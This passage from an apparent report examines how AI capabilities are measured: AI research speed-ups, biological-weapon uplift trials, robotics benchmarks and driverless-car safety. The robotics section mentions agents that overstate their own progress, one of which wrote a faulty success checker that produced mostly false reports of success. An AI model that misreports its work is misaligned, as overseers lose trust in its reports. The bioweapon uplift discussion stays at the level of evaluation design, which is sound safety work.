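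gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that involves no automation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as the result of two years of research coming together. Once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply two years of human research and unused computing power almost at once. gw considers this the explanation that others have to beat, and says METR should have included it. It fits the timing well, and it implies that the rate should fall once OpenAI has caught up.

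The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden earlier progress and made the recent fall look steeper. OpenAI also admits that its sample of unseen text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

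Other measures of OpenAI's progress don't match the loss data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note from 5 December about the mismatch. The loss shows a break in the trend, but the ECI and another capabilities index, the MCI, do not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which can affect their task scores but not their loss. METR says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research. Someone watching OpenAI could therefore find either a sevenfold acceleration or none, depending on the measure.

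Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress is not reflected in the loss. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, newer models scored higher on the ECI than older ones with the same loss. This improvement was 52% as fast as that of the best such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is not sure that this applies to the leading companies' models. If it does, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

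Loss has a clear advantage as a warning because a company can measure it before the later stages of training. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to OpenAI's. Kaplan calls loss an "excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Kaplan also notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

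### How late would the warning come?

A capabilities index lags behind actual progress. Anterola and colleagues add that the newest model can already help with the next round of research, so the true pace may be higher than measured. Confirming a fivefold speed-up also takes at least three months, during which the company makes progress that would normally take 15 months.

Smaller speed-ups take longer to confirm. With a baseline of 16.4 points a year, a doubling adds about 4 points to three months of progress. If each score can be off by 2 points, the difference between two models can be off by 4, enough to hide the whole effect. A fivefold speed-up adds 16 points in the same time and would be obvious. A company that wants to act on a doubling has to wait longer, accept more false alarms or measure more precisely.

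Release dates can also distort the slope. If a company's models improve by one point a month and finish training six months apart, two successive models will differ by six points. If the company waits six months to release the first and three to release the second, the releases will be three months apart. The rate of progress will appear to have doubled, though only the wait has changed. A company could also delay a release to stay below the threshold. Anterola and colleagues prefer to use the date when a model becomes available inside the company, and suggest that outside auditors may have to check it.

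The index also needs a supply of hard benchmarks. When most of its benchmarks saturate, scores rise more slowly even if models are improving as fast as before, and a speed-up may go unnoticed. Anterola and colleagues decided against METR's task-length measure for this reason. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's November report on its latest tests, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write that these capabilities are also becoming more difficult to measure.

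Analysts can add new benchmarks, but their choice may affect the result. Anterola and colleagues cite research showing that the slope of the ECI depends fairly little on which benchmarks it includes. A change in the slope may depend on them more. Epoch AI's fourth measure, built from a set of programming tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in recent training.

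### Does the cause matter?

Extra computing power can produce the same curve as automation. In Anthropic's example, if the computing used for training grew 27-fold in a year and methods improved threefold, as usual, the effective scale-up would again be 81-fold, and progress would have doubled with no help from AI. Anterola and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether spending on training and experiments has also departed from its trend, and whether models are improving unusually fast on tests of AI research. Companies would have to share the spending data, much of which they keep private.

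Anterola and colleagues also argue that a company could reasonably act on the speed-up alone. Faster progress gives people less time to prepare for biological misuse, cyberattacks or job losses, whatever caused it. If a safeguard takes a year to build and the pace of progress doubles, models will have advanced by two years of progress at the old pace by the time the safeguard is ready. This is a strong argument for starting work on safeguards before the cause is known.

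The cause of a speed-up matters more for predicting what happens next. A company cannot increase its computing power 27-fold every year for long, so a speed-up that comes from added computing power should fade. One that comes from automation may grow, because better models can do better research. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic's policy therefore considers the cause, but requires only that automation is a plausible one. OpenAI's threshold is stricter because the model has to cause the improvement, so a company could make progress at five times its old pace for months and still dispute whether it had reached the threshold.

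## Why is help with biological weapons hard to measure?

Biological attacks are too rare to track from month to month, as AI companies can do with the pace of their own research, so evaluators have to rely on experiments. They can't run Karnofsky's ideal experiment, in which untrained people try to make and release a weapon with a model's help, because it would be a crime and a single success could kill a great many people.

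A safer version would have volunteers try to produce a harmless virus in a secure laboratory, finding a method, choosing and buying the equipment, and doing all the work themselves. This would be slow and expensive, and people could still disagree about the result. If many volunteers succeeded both with and without the model, the danger would be real, but restricting the model would do little to reduce it. If 5% succeeded with the model and nobody succeeded without it, some people would think that justified very expensive safeguards and others would not.

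Evaluators therefore rely on question sets, trials in which people write plans with a model's help, and laboratory trials, which include the physical work.

### Questions that models answer better than experts

The best-known question set is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed with 57 virologists. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), it has 322 questions, many about practical problems the virologists had faced in their own experiments. Many of the questions include images, and the writers tried to make the answers hard to find with a web search.

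Each question lists several statements, and a correct answer must pick out every true one. Experts answered questions in their own specialities, using anything except AI or help from colleagues, and got about 22% right. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices with and without AI. The table compares the experts with these novices and with Anthropic's models.

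| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5% |
| Experts | 22% |
| Novices with AI models from 2025 | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% |

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 already scored higher than about 95% of the experts. Models can still improve on the test, but it can no longer rule out a dangerous capability in a leading model. Anthropic says it reports the score only to show the trend. Small differences between models also mean little. Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% on an older version of the test, but Anthropic found that Mythos 5 won by 59% to 55% on an updated version.

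Tests of biological knowledge became too easy even earlier. On a test of the theory relevant to weapons, OpenAI's o1 scored about 87%, against 60% for experts. On ProtocolQA, which asks about laboratory procedures, o3 scored 78% and experts averaged 79%. Anthropic later reported 91% for Opus 4.5. The company's report on Mythos Preview left out the tests that Opus 4.5 had saturated.

Making the questions harder would restore some of their usefulness, but automatic grading becomes less reliable as tasks become more open-ended. Anthropic plans to retire one automated test of biological design because its grader may reject designs that would work and accept some that wouldn't.

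### Trials of written plans

In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND published one of the first trials of whether language models help people plan a biological attack. Small teams planned an attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, but the models they tested are long out of date.

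Few AI companies followed with trials of their own. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a trial for only one of seven leading companies, Anthropic. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the drafts.

People who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for the control group, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had set its threshold for stronger safeguards at a ratio of 2.8. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points either side of the 63%, and that margin alone would put the ratio anywhere between 2.0 and 3.0. The trial therefore could not show whether the model was above or below the threshold. Every plan also contained critical failures.

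Anthropic has since used a harder task, in which biologists with doctorates write a complete protocol for recovering a virus. Graders score the protocol and count up to 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably make the whole protocol fail. Before testing Opus 4.5, Anthropic said it would treat either an average score more than twice the control group's or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures as an important signal.

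Participants who used Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as their control group and averaged 5.8 critical failures, so the model narrowly missed the first signal and missed the second by a wider margin. Earlier trials had found ratios of 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7. Only ten people used Opus 4.5, and the control group had 11. If one of the ten had scored about ten percentage points higher, the ratio would have reached 2.

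The ratio also hides some of the change between trials. Participants had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial, and the extra time helped the control group too. The published averages imply that the gap between the groups grew by nearly half, from about 22 percentage points to 33, while the ratio rose only from 1.82 to 1.97. The control group's score also limits how high the ratio can go. In the Opus 4.5 trial that group averaged 34%, so even perfect scores would have been only 2.9 times as high.

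A later trial compared 12 biologists using Mythos Preview with six who had only the internet. Those with the model wrote significantly better protocols, averaging 4.3 critical failures. The best protocol had two, and nobody produced a complete one. An average of 4.3 would have met the second signal Anthropic had named for Opus 4.5, but for this trial Anthropic considered a result notable only if the average was below 1.8, because the virus protocol was already public.

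That argument is reasonable. Anthropic had warned that it might revise its signals, and it was already applying strong safeguards to the model. But a signal is of little use as a warning if the developer changes it as models approach it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer is correcting a mistake or relaxing its standards.

The same trial shows how noisy results from such small groups are. Ten people using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with Anthropic's later figure of 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 group had one less day, and either that or chance could explain the difference.

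### Do people get the best out of a model?

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people alone, AI alone and people using AI. Without a test of the AI alone, a poor result from people using AI could mean either that the model lacks the information or that people fail to use it well.

Zhang and colleagues made all three comparisons on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with AI as without it.

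Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. However, the models often did better on their own than the novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. Similarly, when Anthropic had Mythos Preview write the virus protocol without a human participant, five attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the average for biologists using the model.

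AI made no clear difference in one of the eight sets, where participants scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Everyone in that test received the scientific paper the task was based on, so they didn't have to search for it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the advantage of having a model. Part of the instructions was also missing, and the models sometimes refused to help, so the result is weak evidence for or against a benefit from AI.

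Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 suggest that people get less from a model than it can offer partly because they miss its errors. The model gave overoptimistic plans and presented guesses as figures, and Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors. Scientifically trained staff who were not weapons specialists produced plans that reviewers rated only marginally feasible. These exercises had no control group, so they don't measure how much the model helped.

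### The largest laboratory trial

Most of these studies ended with a written answer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that ended with physical samples. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025.

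Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had the same five tasks, which together represented the work of producing a virus. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

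The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate.

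Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. A separate group of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Measures of partial progress were more favourable to AI. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them. On the central task that participants completed most often, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance in the planned test. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant.

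Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Together, the results suggest that models from mid-2025 helped novices get started and get further, but they don't show that the models helped anyone finish.

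### A chain of four stages

These results can all be right. Suppose a project has four stages, and someone's chances of getting through them are 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. Their chance of completing the project is

**0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0045, or 0.45%**

The table shows what happens if AI helps with different stages.

| Change | Chance of completing the project |
|---|---|
| No help | 0.45% |
| First stage becomes certain | 0.5% |
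| First two stages become certain | 1% |
| Third stage doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.9% |
| Third and fourth stages both double | 1.8% |

If the first stage consists of finding and understanding information, a model that masters it will score very well on a question set but barely change the overall chance of success. Doubling the chance of success at the third stage, from 10% to 20%, helps nearly as much as guaranteeing success at the first two. But an evaluator might not be impressed by that improvement, because someone with a 20% chance still fails four times in five.

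Any of this would be hard to detect in an experiment on the whole chain. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 0.45% to 0.9%, researchers would need about 5,200 people in each group. They could instead test each stage separately, for example by starting everyone at the third stage with the earlier work already done. That would need far fewer people, but it would not show how many could reach that stage on their own.

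Small gains at several stages can also compound. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of the last three stages, the overall chance would rise to about 1.2%, or 2.7 times the original figure. But Hong and colleagues did not find this pattern. Their statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three central tasks, slightly less than for a typical single task, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a substantial effect.

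### When people can go round a stage

The chain assumes that everyone has to pass through the same four stages and gets one chance at each. In practice, a person who can't do something may find someone who can, or choose a different method. Anterola and colleagues describe how to allow for such substitutes when modelling cyberattacks. If either of two routes is enough, and their chances of success are p₁ and p₂, then

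**chance of getting through = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)**

If the third stage in the example had a second, equally difficult route, the chance of getting through it would rise from 10% to 19%. The overall chance would rise to 0.86%, almost as much as if AI had doubled the person's skill at that stage. A model could provide this benefit just by pointing out the second route. The formula assumes that failing on one route doesn't make failure on the other more likely, which may be false for someone who lacks a basic skill.

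Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success, so a model that makes attempts faster could help a great deal even if it makes none of them better. In the laboratory trial, people with AI completed the most common central task about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Participants could try as often as they liked within the eight weeks, but a determined attacker might keep going much longer.

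Human expertise can also substitute for AI. Someone who is trained, or can hire a trained person, may need a model less, so it could give them little uplift even though the danger they pose is large.

### Is hands-on skill still a barrier?

Much of the reassurance people take from laboratory trials depends on the importance of tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from doing a task rather than reading about it. A written protocol may not tell a beginner what a healthy sample looks like or how to avoid contaminating it. Anthropic stresses that there would be a significant gap between writing even a protocol with a perfect score and carrying it out, because the work is difficult for experts too. It also acknowledges that experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters.

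Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse. They and their colleagues at SecureBio have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They think the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational skills, so inexperience is weak protection.

Hong and colleagues' trial gives each side some support. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which fits the idea that people learn practical skills by watching. Participants who used AI more did no better on the most common central task. But the researchers had expected that task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, and more than half of the control group managed it without a mentor or AI.

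The other two central tasks had much lower success rates. On one of them, the models contributed to the failures by often recommending the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but their requests were correct at about the same rate. A lack of hands-on skill can't explain these errors, because the participants had not yet started the practical work.

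*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the transcripts of participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had often given incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

This is the best available evidence that the barriers are weakening, but it is indirect. Correct advice would have removed one cause of failure, but nobody knows how many participants would then have failed at the next step. Anyone who argues that beginners need only basic skills also has to explain why only nine of 153 people completed the central tasks in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock. Eight weeks may have been too short for some participants, but the physical work was clearly not easy for most beginners, with or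 without help from a 2025 model.

Other changes could reduce how much skill a person needs. Hong and colleagues suggest that augmented reality could help AI demonstrate techniques instead of describing them, and they mention tools that automate laboratory work. A trial in which people type questions into a chatbot would not measure either effect.

### Two readings of a null result

One possible explanation for a trial finding no significant difference is that AI does not help much, because models are good at supplying information but beginners mostly fail for other reasons. The laboratory trial supports this for models from mid-2025. The participants had unfiltered access to the best models available, sent them an average of 23 prompts a day and had far more laboratory time than most volunteers would give. If the models had turned beginners into competent laboratory workers, the difference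 would have been hard to miss.

The trial may instead have been too small, and its participants too inexperienced with AI, to show what the models could do. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. The group's confidence that the models were helping also fell between the second week and the eighth. People who use AI every day might get better answers and notice more of the mistakes, and someone planning an attack would have a reason to learn to use it well.

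How reassuring the trial is depends on how large an effect would be worrying. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase in performance as an example of the smallest effect of safety concern. The laboratory trial is reassuring by that standard, since its interval for the central tasks ends at 2.62. It is much less reassuring if a doubling would be worrying, because the interval includes a doubling. Even a doubling might matter if a success could cause enormous harm.

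The null result is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect in 2025, but poor evidence against a moderate one. We can infer little from it about the models of late 2026, which give better advice. A positive result would also have been open to dispute, because the participants didn't have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and one of the tasks was simpler than its real equivalent. Even if the group with AI had done much better, that would not have shown that it could complete a whole project.

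### Trials that finish after the models have changed

The laboratory trial began on 26 June 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026. GPT-5 came out during the trial, and participants received Opus 4.1 only four days before it ended. By the time of publication, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. Results from a trial that began in early December 2026 and kept to the same schedule would appear in August 2027, not counting the months needed to design it and recruit participants.

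Companies also have less reason to run these trials on their best models when the results would not change which safeguards they apply. Anthropic reserves its more expensive uplift trials for weaker models that might qualify for lighter safeguards. It did not repeat its weapons-acquisition trial with Opus 4.6 because any model at least as capable as Opus 4 already gets the stronger protections. This saves money, but it leaves the least public evidence about the models that matter most.

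Independent researchers may find the newest models harder to test. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. The version for general use, Fable 5, has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology.

Further trials could still settle some questions. Larger groups could rule out moderate effects on individual tasks. Researchers could compare beginners with participants thoroughly trained in using AI to see how much of the shortfall comes from poor use. They could also record every step, as Hong and colleagues did, to learn from people who don't finish. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skills.

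Researchers can keep a trial's results current more quickly by putting its old questions to new models, as Rodriguez and colleagues did when they compared advice from 2025 and 2026. If a new model still gives the advice that misled participants in 2025, researchers have some reason to expect the same failures. But if it gives the right advice, they would need another trial to learn whether beginners would follow it successfully.

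## What can be measured in robotics and other physical research?

Robotics tests depend on physical work, as laboratory biology tests do, but most of the tasks are harmless, so evaluators seldom need a safer proxy. AI's ability in robotics can mean three things, and what a test can show depends on which one is meant. The first is a robot's skill at tasks such as folding towels. The second is an AI system's ability to help people who work with robots, for instance by writing code that reads a robot's sensors. The third is the ability to automate robotics research, which means inventing and testing better robots and better ways to control them. Anthropic's threshold covers only the third, and evaluators know least about it.

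An AI system can be good at controlling robots without being good at robotics research, or the reverse. If human engineers spent ten years perfecting a robot that folds towels, the robot's skill would not show that AI can do research. An AI system might design a better robot hand without being able to control one.

### Robot skill in simulation

A robot benchmark measures how often a robot succeeds at tasks such as putting a mug on a coaster. Much of this testing uses simulators, programs that model the robot, the objects and the forces between them. A simulator can reset the scene instantly and run many attempts at once.

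LIBERO, a popular set of 40 simulated household tasks, is saturated. *PolaRiS* (2025) found that nearly all the control systems it tested scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, although some did well on real robots and others did badly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists a system that has since reached 99.1%. Developers have responded with harder versions. *CogACT2* (2026) describes one that turns the 40 tasks into 10,030 by varying features such as the lighting, camera angle and wording of the instructions.

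*X2Real* (2026), a newer simulated benchmark, gives three reasons simulated scores can mislead. The simulator may get the appearance of objects, the physics or the robot's movements wrong. The tasks may be too narrow, often only picking things up and putting them down. Finally, because a simulated scene can be reproduced exactly, a developer can tune a system to the test, or even have it memorise particular scenes. The best system on X2Real succeeded 53.9% of the time in conditions like those it was trained in, but only 34.3% of the time in unfamiliar ones.

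Contact between objects makes measurement particularly difficult. Han and colleagues point out that a grasp can look right in a picture even though the object is slipping. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) audits simulators for contact errors, which evaluators could mistake for failures of the control system.

Careful simulation can predict real performance quite well. After its developers matched the simulator to real robots, X2Real's scores correlated at 0.84 with real results. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, and a positive but less certain relationship for opening and closing things. Squared, those correlations are 0.71 and 0.92, far above the 0.25 that Vaccaro and colleagues suggested as a minimum for a proxy task. The relationship may weaken once developers train their systems to do well in the simulator.

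### Robot skill on real machines

The largest recent test on real robots ran for 41 days in September and October 2026. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, hired up to 30 full-time operators and tested eight AI systems at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. In one part of the test, an operator invented a task using whatever was at hand. Two systems attempted it in turn, and the operator judged them without knowing which was which. *RoboArena* (2025) had used a similar method to make 612 comparisons with one type of robot arm. Nguyen and colleagues made 5,699, or about 140 a day, with four types of robot.

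In another part of the study, Nguyen and colleagues trained five specialised systems on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, then gave them 25 attempts at each task. The table compares the best results with those from simulation.

| Test | Setting | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Simulation, 40 tasks | 99% |
| X2Real | Simulation, 44 tasks | 54% in familiar conditions, 34% in unfamiliar ones |
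| RoboDojo | Simulation, 42 tasks | 31% (September 2026) |
| RoboColosseum, with demonstrations | Real robots, 20 tasks | 94% on a two-armed robot, 0% on a humanoid |
| RoboColosseum, without demonstrations | Real robots, a new task each time | No more than 13% in any category of task |

Without demonstrations, the systems completed 30.7% of the tasks that operators rated easiest and 0.4% of those they rated hardest. Three of the eight systems were general-purpose language models. Two of these, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, got 11 to 12 percentage points further through their tasks on average than specialised rivals did. The third, Grok 4.7, did worse than its rivals.

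No single number describes robot skill. Systems that ranked high on one type of robot often ranked low on another, and rankings without demonstrations did not predict rankings with demonstrations well. A system that fails all 25 of its attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 11%, at 95% confidence.

Even so, robot skill is much easier to measure than help with laboratory biology. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models controlled a pair of robot arms live, and a typical attempt took 12.8 minutes. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% takes 860 attempts. At that speed, one robot could make them in 23 eight-hour days, plus the time an operator spent resetting the scene. The equivalent biology trial would take more than six years.

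### Helping people who work with robots

The best-known uplift trial in robotics is Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025). In August 2025, it randomly divided eight Anthropic staff, none with much experience of robots, into two teams. Each team had a day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. One could use Claude, and the other had only the internet. Both teams began with the manufacturer's controller, then wrote their own program to steer the robot, and finally tried to make it find and fetch the ball by itself.

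The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed some incorrect claims online and gave up on the easiest way to connect until the organisers gave them a hint. But that team wasquicker at writing a program to steer the robot and at working out how to track its position. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball on its own.

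With only one team in each condition, nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to Claude rather than the people. Even if Claude had made no difference, the team using it would have had an even chance of being faster. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it probably slowed them more than it would have slowed other people. Anthropic had chosen a task that was suitably difficult for detecting uplift in one day, which is sensible for a small trial but makes the result a poor estimate of uplift in robotics generally.

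In a follow-up, also called *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had a newer model, Opus 4.7, do the programming without human help. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it.

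A nineteenfold difference is unlikely to be due to an unlucky choice of team. But the model still could not make the robot fetch the ball, while a staff member with more robotics experience managed to program it to do so. The tasks the model completed mostly involved connecting to an existing robot and using its sensors. None involved designing a robot or developing the low-level control of its movements, so they cover little of what a robotics research team does.

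### Automating the research

There appears to be no public test of whether AI can automate the work of a large robotics research team. The closest experiment is *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), in which coding agents did part of the research on real robots, using eight stations with one two-armed robot each. The agents read the literature, proposed ideas, changed the training code, tested the results on the robots and copied whatever worked for other agents. They developed control systems that succeeded 99% of the time at delicate tasks such as cutting a zip tie.

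The 99% figure allows the robot eight retries. Eight independent attempts with a 44% chance of success each would also give 99%, though these retries were not independent, because the robot could respond to its previous failure. People also chose the tasks and hardware, and before the research began they helped the agents build automatic ways to reset the scene and check for success.

The experiment also showed how much the physical world slows research down. In simulation, all three agents that Xiao and colleagues compared could solve a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block into place. Two of them failed on a real robot, where friction and the movement of objects were less predictable. Using eight robots instead of one made this task only 2.5 times faster, cutting the time from about five hours to two. The agents spent more time reading each other's work, and each robot spent more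 time idle.

Wang and colleagues found that agents can easily overestimate their own progress. In their experiment, agents practised each physical task for up to 12 hours, reset the scene themselves and usually stopped after ten successes in a row. Six practice runs reached ten, but when an operator set up ten new scenes, only one of the six resulting programs succeeded in all of them, and two succeeded in just four. The agents had rarely given themselves difficult starting positions. In a simulated experiment, one agent wrote a faulty program to check its own success, and 91% of the program's 699 reports of success were wrong. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

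Wang and colleagues also had agents collect data and train a robot control model. This is closer to research, but it was done only in simulation. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) reports another simulated project, in which an agent worked on a four-legged robot's walking. It describes a single case and does not test such agents more generally.

### What a direct test would need

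A robot can get better at a task without any improvement in the research behind it. Han and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to grasp. Its skill improves if it learns from its failed attempts. If the system also detects that its data contain too few examples of slipping, changes how it collects data and keeps using the new method, it has changed the research process.

To find out whether the new process is better, evaluators would give the old and new processes the same starting robot and equal amounts of robot time, computing and human help. They would then compare the gains on tasks that neither process had seen:

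**gain = success rate after the research − success rate before it**

Suppose a robot starts at 40%. If human researchers raise this to 60% in a month and an AI system raises it to 70%, the gains are 20 and 30 percentage points. Evaluators would have to repeat the comparison many times, because runs with the same set-up can differ as widely as Wang and colleagues' runs did. They could also give the researchers and the AI system the same data, to separate skill at using data from skill at collecting it.

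Testing AI systems on robotics research is slow and expensive. Robots are scarce, and a month of research on one takes a month however fast the AI system thinks. Failures can damage equipment. For safety, Nguyen and colleagues stopped testing one system on a task after one attempt, and another after nine. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, practice wore through the pads on the robots' grippers. Returning a robot to its starting position may not restore a worn part or cool an overheated motor, so later attempts may not be comparable with earlier ones. Few of the organisations that test AI for dangerous capabilities have a robotics laboratory. Anthropic's threshold also concerns large, top-tier teams, whose projects can last years and include designing new hardware.

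Anthropic's tests of AI research already include some of the software work. In one, Claude has to train a control model for a simulated four-legged robot. Such tests may not predict how well a model would do the rest of robotics research. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that if its models approached the AI research threshold, it would need to monitor their ability with robots and other hardware, because that ability might improve abruptly. It repeated Project Fetch in June 2026. Its models have since met the threshold, but its policy still limits the evaluations to AI research.

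### Energy and weapons

Energy research also combines quick digital work with slow physical work. An AI system can propose a thousand battery materials in an afternoon, but somebody has to make them, and finding out how a battery ages can take months or years of charging and discharging. A new type of power plant takes even longer. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that a system can score well on a benchmark and still be impractical in a laboratory, and argues that tests of separate parts of the work are not evidence about a whole research campaign. Evaluators could test how well AI chooses materials or plans experiments, but there seems to be no public test of whether it can automate energy research.

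The same is true of weapons development, where secrecy adds to the difficulty. Governments hold most of the test sites and the records of past programmes that evaluators would need for comparison. A civilian evaluator could use a proxy, such as designing aircraft parts, but might not be allowed to learn how closely it resembled the real work. Governments could run better tests themselves, but they would probably keep the results secret, so outsiders could not check a company's claim that its models fell short of the threshold.

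### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are robots whose performance the public can follow in detail, because every journey adds to the data. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In an analysis of more than 270 million of those miles, Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. The reduction was 841 crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers.

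Waymo produced this analysis itself, and it covers only the places where the company operates. Quartz (2026) reports the criticism that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently studied about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Institute found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers overall, but a higher rate in Austin. The two studies count different kinds of crash over different periods, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but both found a large reduction overall.

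Evidence this good is available only after a system is in wide use. At the rates in Waymo's analysis, human drivers would have about four injury crashes in a million miles. A car no safer than a human driver would have one or none over that distance about one time in nine, so a good record over the first million miles could easily be luck. Over ten million miles, human drivers would have about 38 crashes and Waymo seven, a difference that would be hard to explain by luck. Waymo now drives over 4 million miles a week, so it covers ten million in less than three weeks, but only because its fleet is already large.

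Crash records also measure safety rather than research ability. They can show that this year's cars are safer than last year's, but not whether human engineers or an AI system made the improvements.

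## Which capabilities give the most useful early warning?

There seems to be no public test of whether AI can automate robotics, energy or weapons research, so advance warning has to come from other measurements. A useful leading indicator has a known link to the danger and changes well before the danger arrives. It seldom misses a real danger or raises a false alarm, and its results come quickly. Few measurements do well on all these criteria, because the tests most closely linked to a danger are often the slowest.

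### Usable warning time

Lead time is how long before the danger a measurement would first give a positive result, if testers could make it instantly. Testing and building safeguards both use up some of that time:

**usable warning time = lead time − time to measure − time to respond**

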